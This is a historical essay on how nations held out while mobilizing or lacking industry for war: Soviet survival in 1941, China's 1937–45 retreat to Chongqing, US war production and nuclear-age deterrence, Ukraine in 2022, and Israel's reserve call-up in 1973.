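German policy helped Stalin because Hitler intended to give Russian peasants nothing, which left the farmers who were dividing up the fields with little to gain from a German victory. In the north Caucasus, where the Germans allowed some farmers to leave the collectives, more people collaborated. This suggests a less brutal occupation could have been much more dangerous to the Soviet state.

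Coercion probably doesn't explain everything. In his earlier essay on 1941, Harrison also stressed volunteers, local initiative and national feeling, and noted that compulsion in the wartime construction industry worked badly when managers ignored morale. The model can account for this by giving people a higher payoff for defending their families and country. But nobody can measure that payoff, so the model is better at explaining how a collapse could have happened than at showing how near it was. Harrison accepts that nobody can measure how close the Soviet Union came to collapse, but he has no doubt that it came close.

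If he is right, a fairly small amount of outside help could have made a large difference. Lend-Lease, the American programme of military aid, and other Allied supplies increased the resources available to the Soviet Union by about 5 per cent in 1942 and about 10 per cent in each of the next two years. Most of this aid went to the army, but it left more of the country's own output for civilians. Nikita Khrushchev recalled Stalin saying several times that the Soviet Union would have lost the war without Allied aid. That may be true of the later years, but American aid cannot explain how the country survived 1941. The United States extended its first $1 billion of Lend-Lease credit in November of that year, when the Soviet Union had already been replacing its lost divisions for more than four months.

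## China from 1937 to 1945: trading territory for time without an industrial base

China is the clearest case of a country that survived for years without industrial mobilization. It lost most of its modern industry in the first sixteen months of its war with Japan and never replaced it, yet it was still fighting when Japan surrendered in 1945. The Soviet Union survived 1941 by raising new armies while its factories were already making weapons on a large scale, but China had few such factories. When fighting broke out near Beijing in July 1937, China depended on imports for modern weapons, and its generals thought they needed another six to twelve months to prepare for war.

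### From Shanghai to Chongqing

Chiang Kai-shek, who led China's Nationalist government, opened a second front at Shanghai on 13 August 1937. About 50,000 Chinese troops, including some 30,000 trained by German advisers, surrounded fewer than 5,000 Japanese. Both sides sent reinforcements, and at one stage the Japanese took a month to advance 10 km. In early November another Japanese force landed south of the city, and Chiang ordered a retreat to avoid encirclement.

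The figures in this table for the largest battles of the retreat come from *Chiang Kai-shek's Strategy Development and Transition of Top Priorities in Sino-Japanese War*, a study by Kutoh, a Japanese air force major.

| | City fell | Chinese troops | Japanese troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 12 November 1937 | over 500,000 | over 200,000 |
| Xuzhou | 19 May 1938 | 450,000 | 300,000 |
| Wuhan | 24 October 1938 | 1.1 million | 350,000 |

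On 20 November 1937 the government announced that it would move the capital from Nanjing to Chongqing, in the western province of Sichuan. Most ministries stopped first at Wuhan, where several railways met the Yangtze. Nanjing fell on 13 December, and Japanese soldiers then massacred prisoners and civilians there. The official Chinese death toll is 300,000, though some historians' estimates are much lower. By Kutoh's figures, China suffered more than 400,000 casualties in the battle for Wuhan and Japan suffered 200,000. Chiang then withdrew to Chongqing.

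Japan had taken fourteen months to advance about 700 km from Shanghai to Wuhan, less than 2 km a day. Chongqing, the new capital in Sichuan, was roughly another 700 km away, behind mountains. Japan did not attempt another major ground offensive until 1944. Sichuan was safe from the Japanese army, but Japanese bombers could still reach Chongqing. *The People's War* (Thompson, 2018) describes the novelist Lao She watching the city burn after a raid in May 1939.

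### What the factories and arsenals could make

Before the war, the western provinces had less than a tenth of China's modern factories. The government tried to move industry there from the east, but reports of how much it moved differ widely. Time's *Background For War* lists 132 plants moved by the end of 1938, half of them machine shops, and 25,000 tons of machinery. Porters carried the machinery for hundreds of miles. *Astonishing Feat*, a newspaper report from April 1939, gives 330 plants and 130,000 tons of equipment. The reports may count different things, and a government seeking foreign support had reason to publicize high figures.

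A relocated plant could also sit mostly idle. *Astonishing Feat* describes a cotton mill that had been moved 1,000 miles to a bare hillside, where only 2,500 of its 50,000 spindles were running, in temporary sheds.

Arms manufacturing was the Nationalist government's largest industry. According to Howard's *Workers at War*, the Chongqing-based arms industry employed 60,000 workers, administrators and technicians. *Aid to China Involves the U.S. Army*, a chapter of the American army's official history, reports that Chinese arsenals could make rifles, machine guns, mortars and even field guns, but shortages of explosives and nonferrous metals kept output to "a trickle". In November 1941, the head of Chinese ordnance told an American officer that he could supply rifles for thirty divisions but had no powder or metals to make ammunition for them.

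*The Ambassador in China (Stuart) to the Secretary of State* reported in 1947 that fifteen arsenals were scheduled to make 9,000 rifles and 11 million rounds of ammunition a month. These postwar figures are only a guide to the scale of wartime production. Soviet factories made thirty times as many rifles a month in late 1941. The Chinese army had about a million rifles that year, so 11 million rounds would have given each rifle eleven shots a month, with nothing left for the machine guns.

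China could replace men far more easily than weapons. In 1941 it had about 3.8 million men under arms but only some 800 artillery pieces. A typical division had six or seven thousand men, too few rifles and no artillery of its own.

### Was the retreat planned?

Many accounts describe China's retreat as a deliberate policy of trading space for time, which meant giving up territory to stretch and tire the Japanese forces while waiting for conditions to improve. Chiang Kai-shek's son Chiang Wei-kuo later argued that even the battle of Shanghai served this policy, by disrupting the Japanese advance and preparing for a war of endurance.

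Some evidence suggests that Chiang planned to trade territory for time. In July 1934 he told army officers that China could resist a stronger Japan by defending one position after another, without having to defeat it outright. In 1935 he began building strongpoints in Sichuan.

Kutoh, drawing on published extracts from Chiang's diary, argues that Chiang gradually adopted the strategy of trading territory for time. In August 1937 Chiang expected to win at Shanghai and hoped that Western powers with interests in the city would then mediate. He worried that a war lasting more than a year would allow the Communists and regional warlords to start a civil war. In mid-September he was still unsure whether to seek a decisive battle at Shanghai or spread his troops inland for a long war. He went on considering peace until 16 January 1938, when the Japanese prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, announced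 that Japan would no longer deal with Chiang's government.

Chiang's conduct at Shanghai supports this account. If he had already intended to retreat to Sichuan, he would have had good reason to save his best divisions. The Scholar's Stage's *Chiang Kai Shek’s Gamble* suggests that the troops he sent to Shanghai in September could have manned a fortified line behind the city, which might have prevented a disastrous retreat. Chiang seems to have prepared Sichuan years in advance as a fallback and used it once his attempts at a quick settlement had failed.

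The American official history casts doubt on the claim that China traded space for time. It reports that most Chinese divisions had moved into the countryside as the Japanese advanced past them, rather than going west to wait for new weapons. This is good evidence that Chiang was not preparing a great counterattack. It is weaker evidence against a strategy of endurance because, according to the same history, China divided its army among twelve regional commands mainly to stop Japan from ending the war with one blow. In *China at War* (2017), the historian Hans van de Ven also argues that the withdrawal forced Japan to spread out its troops.

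### Mao's three stages

The Communist leader Mao Zedong set out the best-known theory of this kind of war in "On Protracted War" (May 1938), collected in *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*. Mao argued against people who thought resistance was hopeless and others who expected a quick victory.

Mao accepted that size alone would not save China, since Britain had conquered India. He thought the war would be long because the two sides had different strengths. Japan had the better army and economy, but it was short of men and resources and was making enemies abroad. China was weak but very large, it was becoming more united, and he expected it to gain foreign support. Japan's advantages would matter most at first, and China's would grow with time. He predicted three stages:

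1. Japan attacks and takes cities, while China relies mainly on mobile forces.
2. Japan runs short of troops, stops advancing and tries to secure what it holds. Chinese guerrillas attack behind its lines until it controls only about a third of the occupied territory. China grows stronger, and the balance of forces gradually reverses.
3. China counterattacks with its regular armies and recovers its lost territory.

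Mao was right that Japan would stop advancing, but he overestimated how long the advance would take. He thought capturing Wuhan, Canton and the north-western city of Lanzhou would take one and a half to two years. Japan captured Wuhan and Canton within five months but never reached Lanzhou. His account of the second stage fits what followed in much of northern China reasonably well.

Mao's third stage, a general counteroffensive, never came because Japan surrendered before China could launch one. Mao had written that China's own strength would not be enough for this stage without foreign help and changes inside Japan. These conditions make his theory more realistic but harder to test, since he could not say when the help would come or how much China would need.

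### Why Japan could not finish the war

In 1938 China had 3.1 times the population of Japan and its colonies, 4.9 times their territory and, on Harrison's figures, about 1.4 times their GDP. But its income per head was less than half as high, and its economy broke down under attack, as poor countries' economies usually did. Harrison thinks China avoided immediate destruction only because it was too large for Japan to occupy completely, while the part Japan did occupy was "too poor and rebellious to exploit systematically".

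Germany had a similar problem in Europe. Harrison reports that Germany extracted 30 to 40 per cent of the wartime national product of France, the Netherlands and Norway, but far less from the farming regions of eastern Europe. In 1938 Mao predicted that Japan would have to invest in its conquests for a long time, as it had in Manchuria, before they made a profit.

China's lack of development may also have made it harder to defeat. Kutoh points out that China had no modern centralized state, so it could move its capital fairly easily. Japan kept capturing places that Chiang could by then do without. It took Nanjing after the government had left, and Wuhan when China had nearly finished a new supply road from Burma.

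By the autumn of 1938, according to van de Ven, Japan had concluded that it probably could not force a surrender. It was unwilling to commit the resources needed to march to Chongqing, partly because it feared a Soviet attack in Manchuria. Japan had 23 divisions and 20 independent brigades in China, but much of this force was guarding cities and railways.

George Sliney, an American officer who toured the front in late 1941, called it a delusion that China had fought Japan to a standstill. He reported that Japan could generally advance wherever it wanted and had stopped mostly because its troops could hold only so many miles of front. His report suggests that China's size did more to stop Japan than the Chinese army did, though Japan had to guard such a long front because that army still existed.

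Japan also made a settlement harder. After Konoe's statement of January 1938, Japan's next offer required Chiang to drop his anti-Japanese policy and reorganize his government, which in effect meant expelling the Communists. In 1940 Japan set up a rival government in Nanjing under Wang Jingwei, a senior Nationalist who had changed sides. Chiang believed accepting Japan's terms would cause a revolution against him, so he had little to gain from peace.

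### The price of holding out

China survived, but 14 million of its people died, according to Pacific Standard's *China Lost 14 Million People in World War II*, an interview with the historian Rana Mitter. Mitter thinks Chiang's government, despite its many flaws, has never received enough credit for its part in the war.

Some of the dead were victims of their own government. In June 1938, as Japanese troops advanced west along the railway towards Zhengzhou, Chiang had the dykes of the Yellow River broken. The flood covered about 3,000 square km and, according to Kutoh, drowned hundreds of thousands of people, though many probably died later from hunger and disease. It stranded Japanese tanks and heavy guns in mud and closed one route to Wuhan. But other Japanese forces were already advancing up the Yangtze, and they took Wuhan four and a half months after the flood began. The flood may have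 gained China only some weeks or months.

Inflation did damage more slowly. The government had lost the customs revenue of the coastal cities and printed money to pay its huge army. Prices in unoccupied China rose more than a thousandfold during the war. Some commanders traded with the enemy, and American observers found that many kept their soldiers' pay.

The Nationalists came closest to collapse in 1944. In April Japan began the Ichigo offensive, its largest land operation, with about half a million men. Japan wanted an overland route to south-east Asia and hoped to drive the Nationalists out of the war. By December its troops had broken through central and southern China and entered Guizhou, the province south of Chongqing, but they went no further.

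The Communists gained most from the offensive. They moved into areas that Japanese and Nationalist troops had left, and van de Ven estimates that they had about a million soldiers by 1945, compared with perhaps 30,000 in 1937. Chiang's government survived Japan's attack but lost the civil war to the Communists in 1949.

### Foreign supplies and Japan's other enemies

Japan repeatedly cut China's supply routes. It cut the one through Hong Kong when it captured Canton in October 1938, and the railway from French Indochina in September 1940. Soviet supplies came overland through the north-west. The remaining southern route was the Burma Road. Britain closed it for three months in 1940 under Japanese pressure, and Japan cut it in 1942. After that, most American aid had to come by air over the Himalayas.

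The Burma Road never carried much. Trucks had to take their own fuel for the 715 miles (1,150 km) of mountain road from the Burmese railhead at Lashio to Kunming, and Chongqing was hundreds of miles further on. By one estimate in *Aid to China Involves the U.S. Army*, 14,000 tons had to leave Lashio for 5,000 to reach Chongqing. In May 1941 only 27 per cent of the cargo arriving at Kunming was military goods and metals, while yarn and cloth made up 25 per cent.

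The United States shipped nearly 111,000 tons of Lend-Lease supplies to China between May 1941 and April 1942, but less than 1,300 tons was weapons. The first arms for the Chinese army, including 48 howitzers and 11,000 submachine guns, left America only in October 1941. The shipments also included nearly 25,000 tons of materials for the arsenals, which probably mattered more than the weapons. Some of the cargo never arrived.

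The U.S. Army Center of Military History's *China Defensive* argues that the United States could not have supplied a modern Chinese army over such distances while fighting on two fronts. Van de Ven also blames Allied priorities. A review of his earlier book, *War and Nationalism in China*, accepts his case that Britain and the United States placed too little strategic value on China.

Foreign weapons probably mattered a good deal to China's survival until 1942, because Chinese arsenals could replace so little of what the army lost. American weapons came too late to explain that survival, but China's best divisions entered the war with German arms, and from 1937 the Soviet Union sent hundreds of aircraft and artillery pieces. In October 1940 Chiang warned the American ambassador that China might collapse without more aid. He may have exaggerated because he was asking for aircraft, but he was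 also facing a blockade and a growing conflict with the Communists. In November 1941 the head of Chinese ordnance said that spare parts and ammunition for the Soviet guns were almost exhausted.

Japan's other enemies also helped China by dividing Japanese forces. Before 1941, the Soviet threat discouraged Japan from committing all its forces to China, and the war with the United States then took a growing share of its ships, aircraft and troops. Even so, the Ichigo offensive nearly broke the Nationalists in 1944, when Japan was already losing in the Pacific. If Japan had not gone to war with the United States, China could probably have avoided surrender for several more years, but it is hard to see how China could have driven the Japanese out.

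Chiang seems to have understood this. In his diary he called the day Japan attacked the United States the most pleasant in recent years. In terms of the timing condition in the first section, China had by then held its core for more than four years, but its new divisions were still too poorly armed to recover what it had lost. It needed an ally to mobilize industry, and the United States did not begin doing so until 1940, three years after China's war started.

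## The United States: war production behind two oceans, and what ended that protection

The United States had been mobilizing its industry for about eighteen months when it became China's ally in December 1941, but its forces did not clearly outmatch Japan's until late 1943. The country made many serious mistakes in those years and had time to correct them because two oceans protected it.

### Foreign orders and the Two-Ocean Navy

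No major power was less ready for war in 1939 than the United States. According to Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (1996), the army had fewer than 200,000 men and used trucks in place of tanks during exercises.

*Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, describes how British and French orders started the expansion of American aircraft production. Britain and France ordered more than 1,500 American aircraft between the spring of 1938 and the outbreak of war. American law then barred arms sales to countries at war until November 1939, when Congress let them buy weapons if they paid cash and collected the goods in their own ships. By September 1940 Britain planned to buy more than 14,000 aircraft, including those it had taken over from France.

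By February 1941 the buyers had also committed about $123 million to factory space and machinery. Their orders roughly quadrupled American capacity to make aircraft engines. The official history estimates that this money brought the peak of American aircraft production forward by as much as a year.

The government's own orders were slow at first. In June 1940 Congress cut the permitted profit on aircraft contracts to 8 per cent, and manufacturers refused to sign. They also wanted to write off new plants against tax within five years, in case the emergency ended and left them with empty factories. In August, seven weeks after Congress had voted money for 4,000 aircraft, the War Department had signed contracts for 33. In October Congress gave the manufacturers most of what they wanted, and the government eventually paid almost 90 per cent of the cost of expanding the industry.

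Congress acted faster on warships. On 19 July 1940, less than a month after the French armistice, President Roosevelt signed the *Naval Expansion Act*, usually called the Two-Ocean Navy Act. It authorized 1,325,000 tons of new warships, 15,000 naval aircraft, and up to $250 million for shipyards and for plants to make guns and armour. The National Interest's *Is 2020 Really 1940 for the U.S. Navy?* reports that the navy's request included 18 aircraft carriers and would enlarge the fleet by 70 per cent. The act allotted carriers 200,000 tons, enough for only about seven of the new 27,000-ton *Essex* class, but it let the navy raise or lower the tonnage for each type by up to 30 per cent of the whole programme, or nearly 400,000 tons. This was useful because nobody in 1940 could be sure that carriers would matter more than battleships.

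The early start mattered most for complicated weapons. *The Production Record*, another chapter of the air force history, lists twelve major American combat aircraft of the war. Design work on all twelve had started by the end of January 1941, more than ten months before Pearl Harbor. The P-51 fighter took two years from the start of design to the 500th aircraft, while the B-29 bomber took four. If work on the B-29 had started after Pearl Harbor and taken as long, the 500th would have arrived after the war ended.

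### What Pearl Harbor left intact

Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, in Hawaii, on 7 December 1941. They killed about 2,400 Americans and sank or damaged eight battleships, six of which later returned to service. The Pacific Fleet's three aircraft carriers were elsewhere, and the Japanese did not attack the repair yards, the submarine base or the fuel tanks.

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) concluded that losing the rather old battleships at Pearl Harbor did not substantially reduce the navy's fighting strength compared with Japan's, because Japan already had more carriers and a faster battle fleet. Burning the fuel stored there might have hampered the fleet more than sinking battleships did, perhaps for months. But Hawaii had no aircraft plants or major shipbuilders, so no attack there could have slowed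 American production much.

The Philippines had no such protection. The Survey counts 35 B-17 bombers and 90 P-40 fighters there, many of which Japan destroyed on the ground. The United States could not get reinforcements across the Pacific, and its last large forces in the islands surrendered in May 1942. Japan defeated them in five months, while American factories were already producing more military aircraft than those of any other country.

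Japanese planners had expected the United States to need 18 months to two years before it could go on the offensive. That was about right for an offensive that relied on new production, since the main American advance across the central Pacific began in November 1943, 23 months after Pearl Harbor. But the United States attacked earlier with the forces it already had, landing marines on Guadalcanal, in the Solomon Islands, in August 1942. By the end of October it had lost four large carriers since May, and the only one in the Pacific still fit to fight was the damaged *Enterprise*. The *Essex*, the first of a new class of carriers, entered service on 31 December. If Japan had sunk the remaining carriers that autumn, the American advance would probably have started later, but the new ships would still have arrived.

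### American and Japanese output

The aircraft figures in this table come from *The Production Record* and the warship figures from Mark Harrison. The merchant shipping figures are less reliable because they come from Merchant Navy Ships, a website that reposts them from elsewhere.

| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft | 6,086 | 19,433 | 47,836 | 85,898 | 96,318 |
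| Japanese military aircraft | 4,768 | 5,088 | 8,861 | 16,693 | 28,180 |
| US major warships | no figure | 544 | 1,854 | 2,654 | 2,247 |
| Japanese major warships | 30 | 49 | 68 | 122 | 248 |
| US merchant ships (million tons) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 11.4 | 9.3 |
| Japanese merchant ships (million tons) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Nearly half of the aircraft the United States made in 1941 were trainers, so the total for that year overstates its production of combat aircraft. In 1944 it made 3.4 times as many aircraft as Japan, but that ratio understates the American lead. So many of the American aircraft were heavy bombers and transports that their total weight was about eleven times that of Japan's.

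The United States commissioned one large carrier in 1942, six in 1943, seven in 1944 and three in 1945. It also converted nine cruiser hulls into light carriers, which all entered service in 1943, and built more than 70 small escort carriers for its own navy. According to the Survey, Japan built or converted 17 carriers of all sizes during the war, including six small ones in 1942 and four in 1944. Japan's shipyards were also slower. By the dates in MacDonald (1963), Japan laid down the *Taiho* in July 1941 and took 32 months to complete it. The *Essex* took 20 months, according to Whitman.

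American factories became more efficient as they gained experience. Boeing's Seattle plant needed 35,400 hours of labour for each B-17 in January 1943 and 18,600 a year later. But moving assembly lines were hard to stop for design changes, so the air force sent finished aircraft to be altered at separate centres, which employed 45,000 people at their peak. Ford had trouble adapting car-making methods to building bombers at its huge Willow Run plant, which started production later than most others.

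Japan's early victories slowed its own mobilization. The Survey found that Japanese national output rose by only 3 per cent between 1940 and 1942, but by more than a fifth in the next two years, after the defeats of late 1942 alarmed the government. By then Japan had lost many of its best pilots. The United States did not have more aircraft than Japan in the Pacific war zone until late 1943, more than three years after the Two-Ocean Navy Act.

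Gropman thinks Americans remember this effort too fondly. Five million people were still unemployed at the end of 1941, and the government did not set up the last of its main supervising agencies until May 1943. He argues that better organization could have produced more weapons sooner and perhaps shortened the war. That seems likely, but the United States still won after taking nearly four years to work out who should run its war economy, whereas France was defeated nine months after declaring war.

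### Why neither enemy could reach the factories

German and Japanese bombers could not fly far enough to hit American industry. The longest-range German bomber Harrison lists, the He 177, could fly 3,000 km, but New York is more than 5,000 km from the French coast. Four-engined bombers never made up more than 1.9 per cent of German aircraft production. The longest-range Japanese bombers in the same list could fly 2,250 km, about a quarter of the way from Tokyo to San Francisco.

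Distance protected Japan in the same way for most of the war. American bombers could not regularly attack its main industrial areas until the United States captured islands within about 2,800 km of them. Those raids began only in November 1944. An attacker from across the Pacific therefore needed a fleet, a chain of bases and years of fighting before its bombers could do much damage. Japan sent thousands of bombs across the ocean on balloons, but they killed only six people, all in Oregon in May 1945.

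Ships had much less protection. In January 1942 German submarines, or U-boats, began to attack shipping off the American east coast. The navy had too few escorts and at first did not organize coastal convoys. Many towns kept their lights on, which made passing ships easy to spot at night. By August, U-boats had sunk about 600 ships, totalling some 3 million tons, off the American coast and in the Gulf of Mexico and the Caribbean. Many were tankers carrying oil to the north-eastern states. Losses off the east coast fell quickly after the navy introduced convoys there in May, and the U-boats moved south and then back to the mid-Atlantic.

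The U-boat attacks were dangerous mainly for Britain and the Soviet Union, which depended on supplies from across the Atlantic. The Foreign Economic Administration, the agency in charge of Lend-Lease, valued this aid at $1.2 billion in 1941, $7.0 billion in 1942 and $11.7 billion in 1943. American factories kept working, and in 1942 the country's shipyards built nearly twice the tonnage that U-boats sank in American waters.

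Japan could not replace its losses. It needed ships to import oil, iron ore and aluminium ore, and American submarines, aircraft and mines sank or disabled 8.9 million of the 10.1 million tons of shipping it had during the war. The Survey found that steel production was already falling in 1944, before the main bombing of the home islands. The historian Phillips O'Brien argues, according to Harrison's review of his book, that attacks of this kind, which stopped weapons from being built or from reaching the front, did more to decide the war than the great land battles. Harrison thinks O'Brien takes this too far, but the argument describes Japan's position well. An ocean protects a country's industry only if the industry can work without imports or the country's navy can keep the sea lanes open.

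### Atomic bombs, missiles and the argument over mobilization

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. At first its bombers could have reached most American cities only on one-way flights, but in August 1957 it tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, which could have delivered a warhead in about half an hour. Ships and armies could not slow the missile, so the oceans no longer gave the United States time to mobilize in a nuclear war.

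In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), the American strategist Bernard Brodie argued that a country's ability to fight after an atomic attack would depend on forces that did not need its cities and factories for supplies. He thought war potential would be almost useless if the enemy could destroy it on the first day. In 1954, however, the British government described a "broken-backed" war that might continue after both sides had used most of their nuclear weapons. In such a war, the side with more surviving industry, ships and stocks would still have an advantage.

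The case for mobilization was stronger for wars in which nobody used nuclear weapons. The Korean War began in June 1950, ten months after the Soviet test, and the United States again expanded its army and its arms factories. Political limits also protected some bases from attack. American aircraft could easily have reached Chinese air bases across the Yalu river in Manchuria, but President Truman did not allow a bombing campaign against them, largely for fear of a wider war with the Soviet Union. American bases in Japan, which supplied the war, also went unharmed. The economist Klaus Knorr, in *The War Potential of Nations* (1956), therefore thought that economic potential still mattered for limited wars and for peacetime arms races. Knorr and Brodie were each largely right about the different kinds of war they described.

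### Forces able to survive a first strike

For an all-out nuclear war, governments needed something to replace the time they had lost. They turned to forces that could survive a surprise attack and strike back. The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter explained how hard this was in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959). It was not enough to own many bombers, because an attacker might destroy them on the ground. Wohlstetter listed six things a retaliatory force had to do:

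1. operate safely and affordably in peacetime, without too many false alarms
2. survive the enemy's attack
3. receive a decision to retaliate
4. reach enemy territory
5. get through its air defences
6. destroy the targets despite shelters and other protection

Failure at any step would make the whole force much less useful as a deterrent.

The second step depends heavily on where the weapons are. Suppose a country has 100 bombers at five airfields, and its enemy has ten missiles, each with an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. The enemy aims two missiles at each airfield. An airfield survives only if both miss, which happens 4 per cent of the time, so on average four bombers survive. If the country instead has 100 missiles in separate underground silos, far enough apart that one missile can destroy only one silo, the enemy's ten missiles destroy eight on average and leave 92, which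 is 23 times the number of surviving bombers.

In 1960 the American submarine *George Washington* began its first patrol with 16 nuclear missiles, and the Soviet Union had no reliable way to find it. The United States also put missiles in hardened silos and kept some bombers in the air or ready to take off within minutes. Because a country could not count on building more of these forces after an attack, it had to pay for them in peacetime and keep them ready indefinitely.

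These forces prevent a war only if the enemy believes the threat and has something it is unwilling to lose. If deterrence fails, they can punish the attacker but cannot save their own country's cities. The oceans, by contrast, had protected American factories even after Germany and Japan decided to go to war.

### How Ukraine survived the first weeks

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, it planned to break Ukrainian resistance in about ten days and then occupy the country, according to a 2022 study by Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues for RUSI, a British defence institute. Ukraine is a large country, but it had very little depth in front of Kyiv, which is only about 90 km from Belarus, where many of the Russian troops started.

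Ukraine had to rely on the forces it already had. It had moved aircraft and air defences away from their usual bases shortly before the attack, so the first missile strikes missed many of them. Russian airborne troops seized Hostomel airport, near Kyiv, but Ukrainian artillery and counterattacks kept Russia from flying in reinforcements there. Russian columns then became stuck on a few roads, short of fuel and exposed to ambush. President Volodymyr Zelensky stayed in the capital, which helped prevent the political collapse that Russia seems to have expected. Russia withdrew from the Kyiv region by early April.

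In these weeks, mobilizing troops helped Ukraine more than mobilizing industry. Ukraine called up reservists just before the invasion, and many had recent experience from the war in the Donbas. Britain had delivered about 2,000 light anti-tank missiles in January. But according to the RUSI study, artillery did most to stop the advance on Kyiv, and Ukraine had enough shells for a little over six weeks of heavy fighting. Without more weapons and ammunition from abroad, Ukraine might have survived the attack on Kyiv but lost later in the year.

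### Factories Russia did not strike

Most of the first foreign supplies came from existing stocks. By January 2025 the United States had sent Ukraine more than three million 155 mm artillery shells. American factories were making about 14,000 a month when the war began and about 40,000 three years later, still far below the army's goal of 100,000. Even if they had made 40,000 a month from the start and sent every shell to Ukraine, more than half of the total would have had to come from stocks or foreign purchases. After 1940, American war production had reached full scale in about three years, but this time the United States was not at war and expanded fewer industries.

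Russia had missiles that could reach many of the European factories and depots supplying Ukraine. In March 2022 it attacked a military training base at Yavoriv, about 20 km from Poland, but not the supply centre across the border at Rzeszów. In August 2025 it hit an American-owned electronics factory in Mukachevo, in far western Ukraine. By the end of 2025 it had not openly attacked an arms factory in any NATO country. It most likely held back because it feared war with the alliance, which has nuclear weapons and treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. Russia may also have wanted to save its missiles, or have expected Western support to fade without such an attack, so its restraint doesn't prove that deterrence alone protected the factories.

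Covert attacks carried less risk of war. Western officials blamed Russia for incendiary parcels that caught fire at depots in Germany, Poland and Britain in July 2024. In November 2025 an explosion damaged a Polish railway line used for supplies to Ukraine, and the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, called it sabotage. Such attacks can delay deliveries and make suppliers nervous, but by the end of 2025 they had done far less damage than a missile campaign could have.

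Deterrence also limited what Ukraine's supporters would do. NATO countries sent weapons but no combat units, and for much of the war they restricted Ukraine's use of them against targets inside Russia. North Korea sent Russia shells and Chinese firms supplied components, but Ukraine could not attack their factories without risking a much wider war. To strike inside Russia, Ukraine increasingly relied on its own long-range drones, which by 2024 had hit industrial sites more than 1,000 km from the front.

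Ukraine's access to foreign production also depended on the governments that controlled it. Congress delayed a large aid package for about six months before passing it in April 2024, and Ukrainian gunners had to ration shells while they waited. In March 2025 the Trump administration stopped military aid and intelligence sharing for about a week. That summer, European governments began buying American weapons for Ukraine through a new NATO arrangement.

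Ukraine responded by making more weapons itself. In 2025 its government said that about 40 per cent of the weapons at the front were Ukrainian-made, including millions of small drones a year. Russia could bomb the plants that made them, so Ukraine spread production across many small workshops and moved some of it abroad. In September 2025 Denmark announced that the Ukrainian missile company Fire Point would make rocket fuel there. The plant was within range of Russian missiles, but attacking it would have meant attacking a NATO member.

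## Israel in 1973: fast reserve mobilization in place of depth

Like Ukraine in 2022, Israel in October 1973 had to stop an invasion with the weapons it already had, but it had much less room to retreat. The country was about 15 km wide at the narrowest point of its pre-1967 borders. Egypt and Syria attacked together on 6 October, Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. Most of Israel's soldiers were reservists at home that morning, and the first of them were fighting within about 12 hours.

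### An army made mostly of reservists

Israel had just over three million people, too few to keep a large standing army without crippling its economy. It kept a small force of professional soldiers and conscripts and planned to call up reservists when war threatened. Bar-Joseph's *The 1973 Yom Kippur War* (2009) puts reservists at about 80 per cent of the ground forces. According to the OSD Historical Office's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a Pentagon history, Israel could call up 200,000 reservists. This gave it 275,000 troops and 2,000 tanks, against 380,000 troops and about 3,500 tanks in Egypt and Syria.

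Poland in 1939 needed up to 12 days to raise its later units, but Israel planned to mobilize in about two. Each reservist belonged to a unit and trained for up to a month a year, and the army stored the unit's tanks and weapons in depots. The army also laid out equipment in a standard way. According to the CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975), this meant any man trained on a Centurion tank could join the crew of any other.

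The planners needed at least 48 hours' warning, which military intelligence promised. They also needed a short war, because the economy could not spare 200,000 workers for long.

Israel gained some depth in 1967, when it captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria. Gawrych's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* gives their areas as about 61,000 and 1,150 square km. But the CIA points out that by occupying the east bank of the Suez Canal, Israel lost its advance warning of an Egyptian attack. An Egyptian army previously had to cross Sinai to reach Israeli troops, but in 1973 it could attack them from the positions it used for exercises.

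### Why the warning came late

King Hussein of Jordan warned Prime Minister Golda Meir ten days before the war, and Israeli intelligence officers watched the Egyptian and Syrian armies build up at the front. A state inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), concluded that the officers misread this evidence because they held rigidly to an assumption known as "the conception". They believed Egypt would not go to war until it had the air power to attack Israel's airfields, and Syria would not go to war without Egypt.

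Egypt had also massed troops before without attacking. The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures* quotes Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, who said that an officer seeing such a build-up for the fourth time takes it for a drill. The earlier exercises were a fair reason to doubt that war was coming, but a poor reason to leave most of the army at home, because an exercise and a real attack would look much the same until the last day or so.

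The Agranat Commission similarly thought that the chief of staff, David Elazar, should have proposed a partial call-up at the start of that week and a large one by the morning of 5 October, even without knowing what the enemy intended. It also found no basis for Zeira's promise of timely warning. The army had relied on that promise so completely that it had no detailed plan for the regular troops to face a surprise attack on both fronts without reserves.

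The commission recommended removing Elazar, Zeira and Zeira's head of research. It cleared the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, of direct responsibility because he had followed his advisers, and it praised Meir for ordering a full mobilization. Meir resigned anyway after the report came out.

### The morning of 6 October

On the afternoon of 5 October, military intelligence still rated the chance of war as low. That night in London, Ashraf Marwan, an adviser to the Egyptian president, told the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service that the attack would come the next day. The Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* follows what happened next by the clock:

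- At 03:50 an aide woke Meir with the news. Israeli commanders expected the attack at 18:00.
- At 08:05 she met her advisers. Elazar wanted a large call-up and an air strike on Syria. Dayan wanted a smaller call-up and no strike.
- At 10:15 she promised the American ambassador that Israel would not strike first.
- At about 14:00, during a cabinet meeting, the sirens sounded.

Meir decided on the large call-up at about nine, according to The Jerusalem Post, so the reservists had five hours to mobilize before the attack instead of 48. Some tank crews below the Golan were already loading ammunition when the Syrians attacked. Before the fighting began, Meir had also rejected a preemptive air strike, though it tempted her, because Israel would soon need American weapons and could not risk looking like the aggressor.

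The four-hour error about the time of attack did the most harm in Sinai. The commander there had orders not to provoke Egypt and planned to move his tanks up between 15:00 and 17:00. When the shelling began, only three of his roughly 300 tanks were in position.

The Golan was better prepared. In late September the army had begun moving the 7th Armoured Brigade there from the southern desert. It flew the men north and gave them tanks from local depots. The last battalion arrived two hours before the attack. The move raised the number of Israeli tanks on the Golan from under 80 to about 180.

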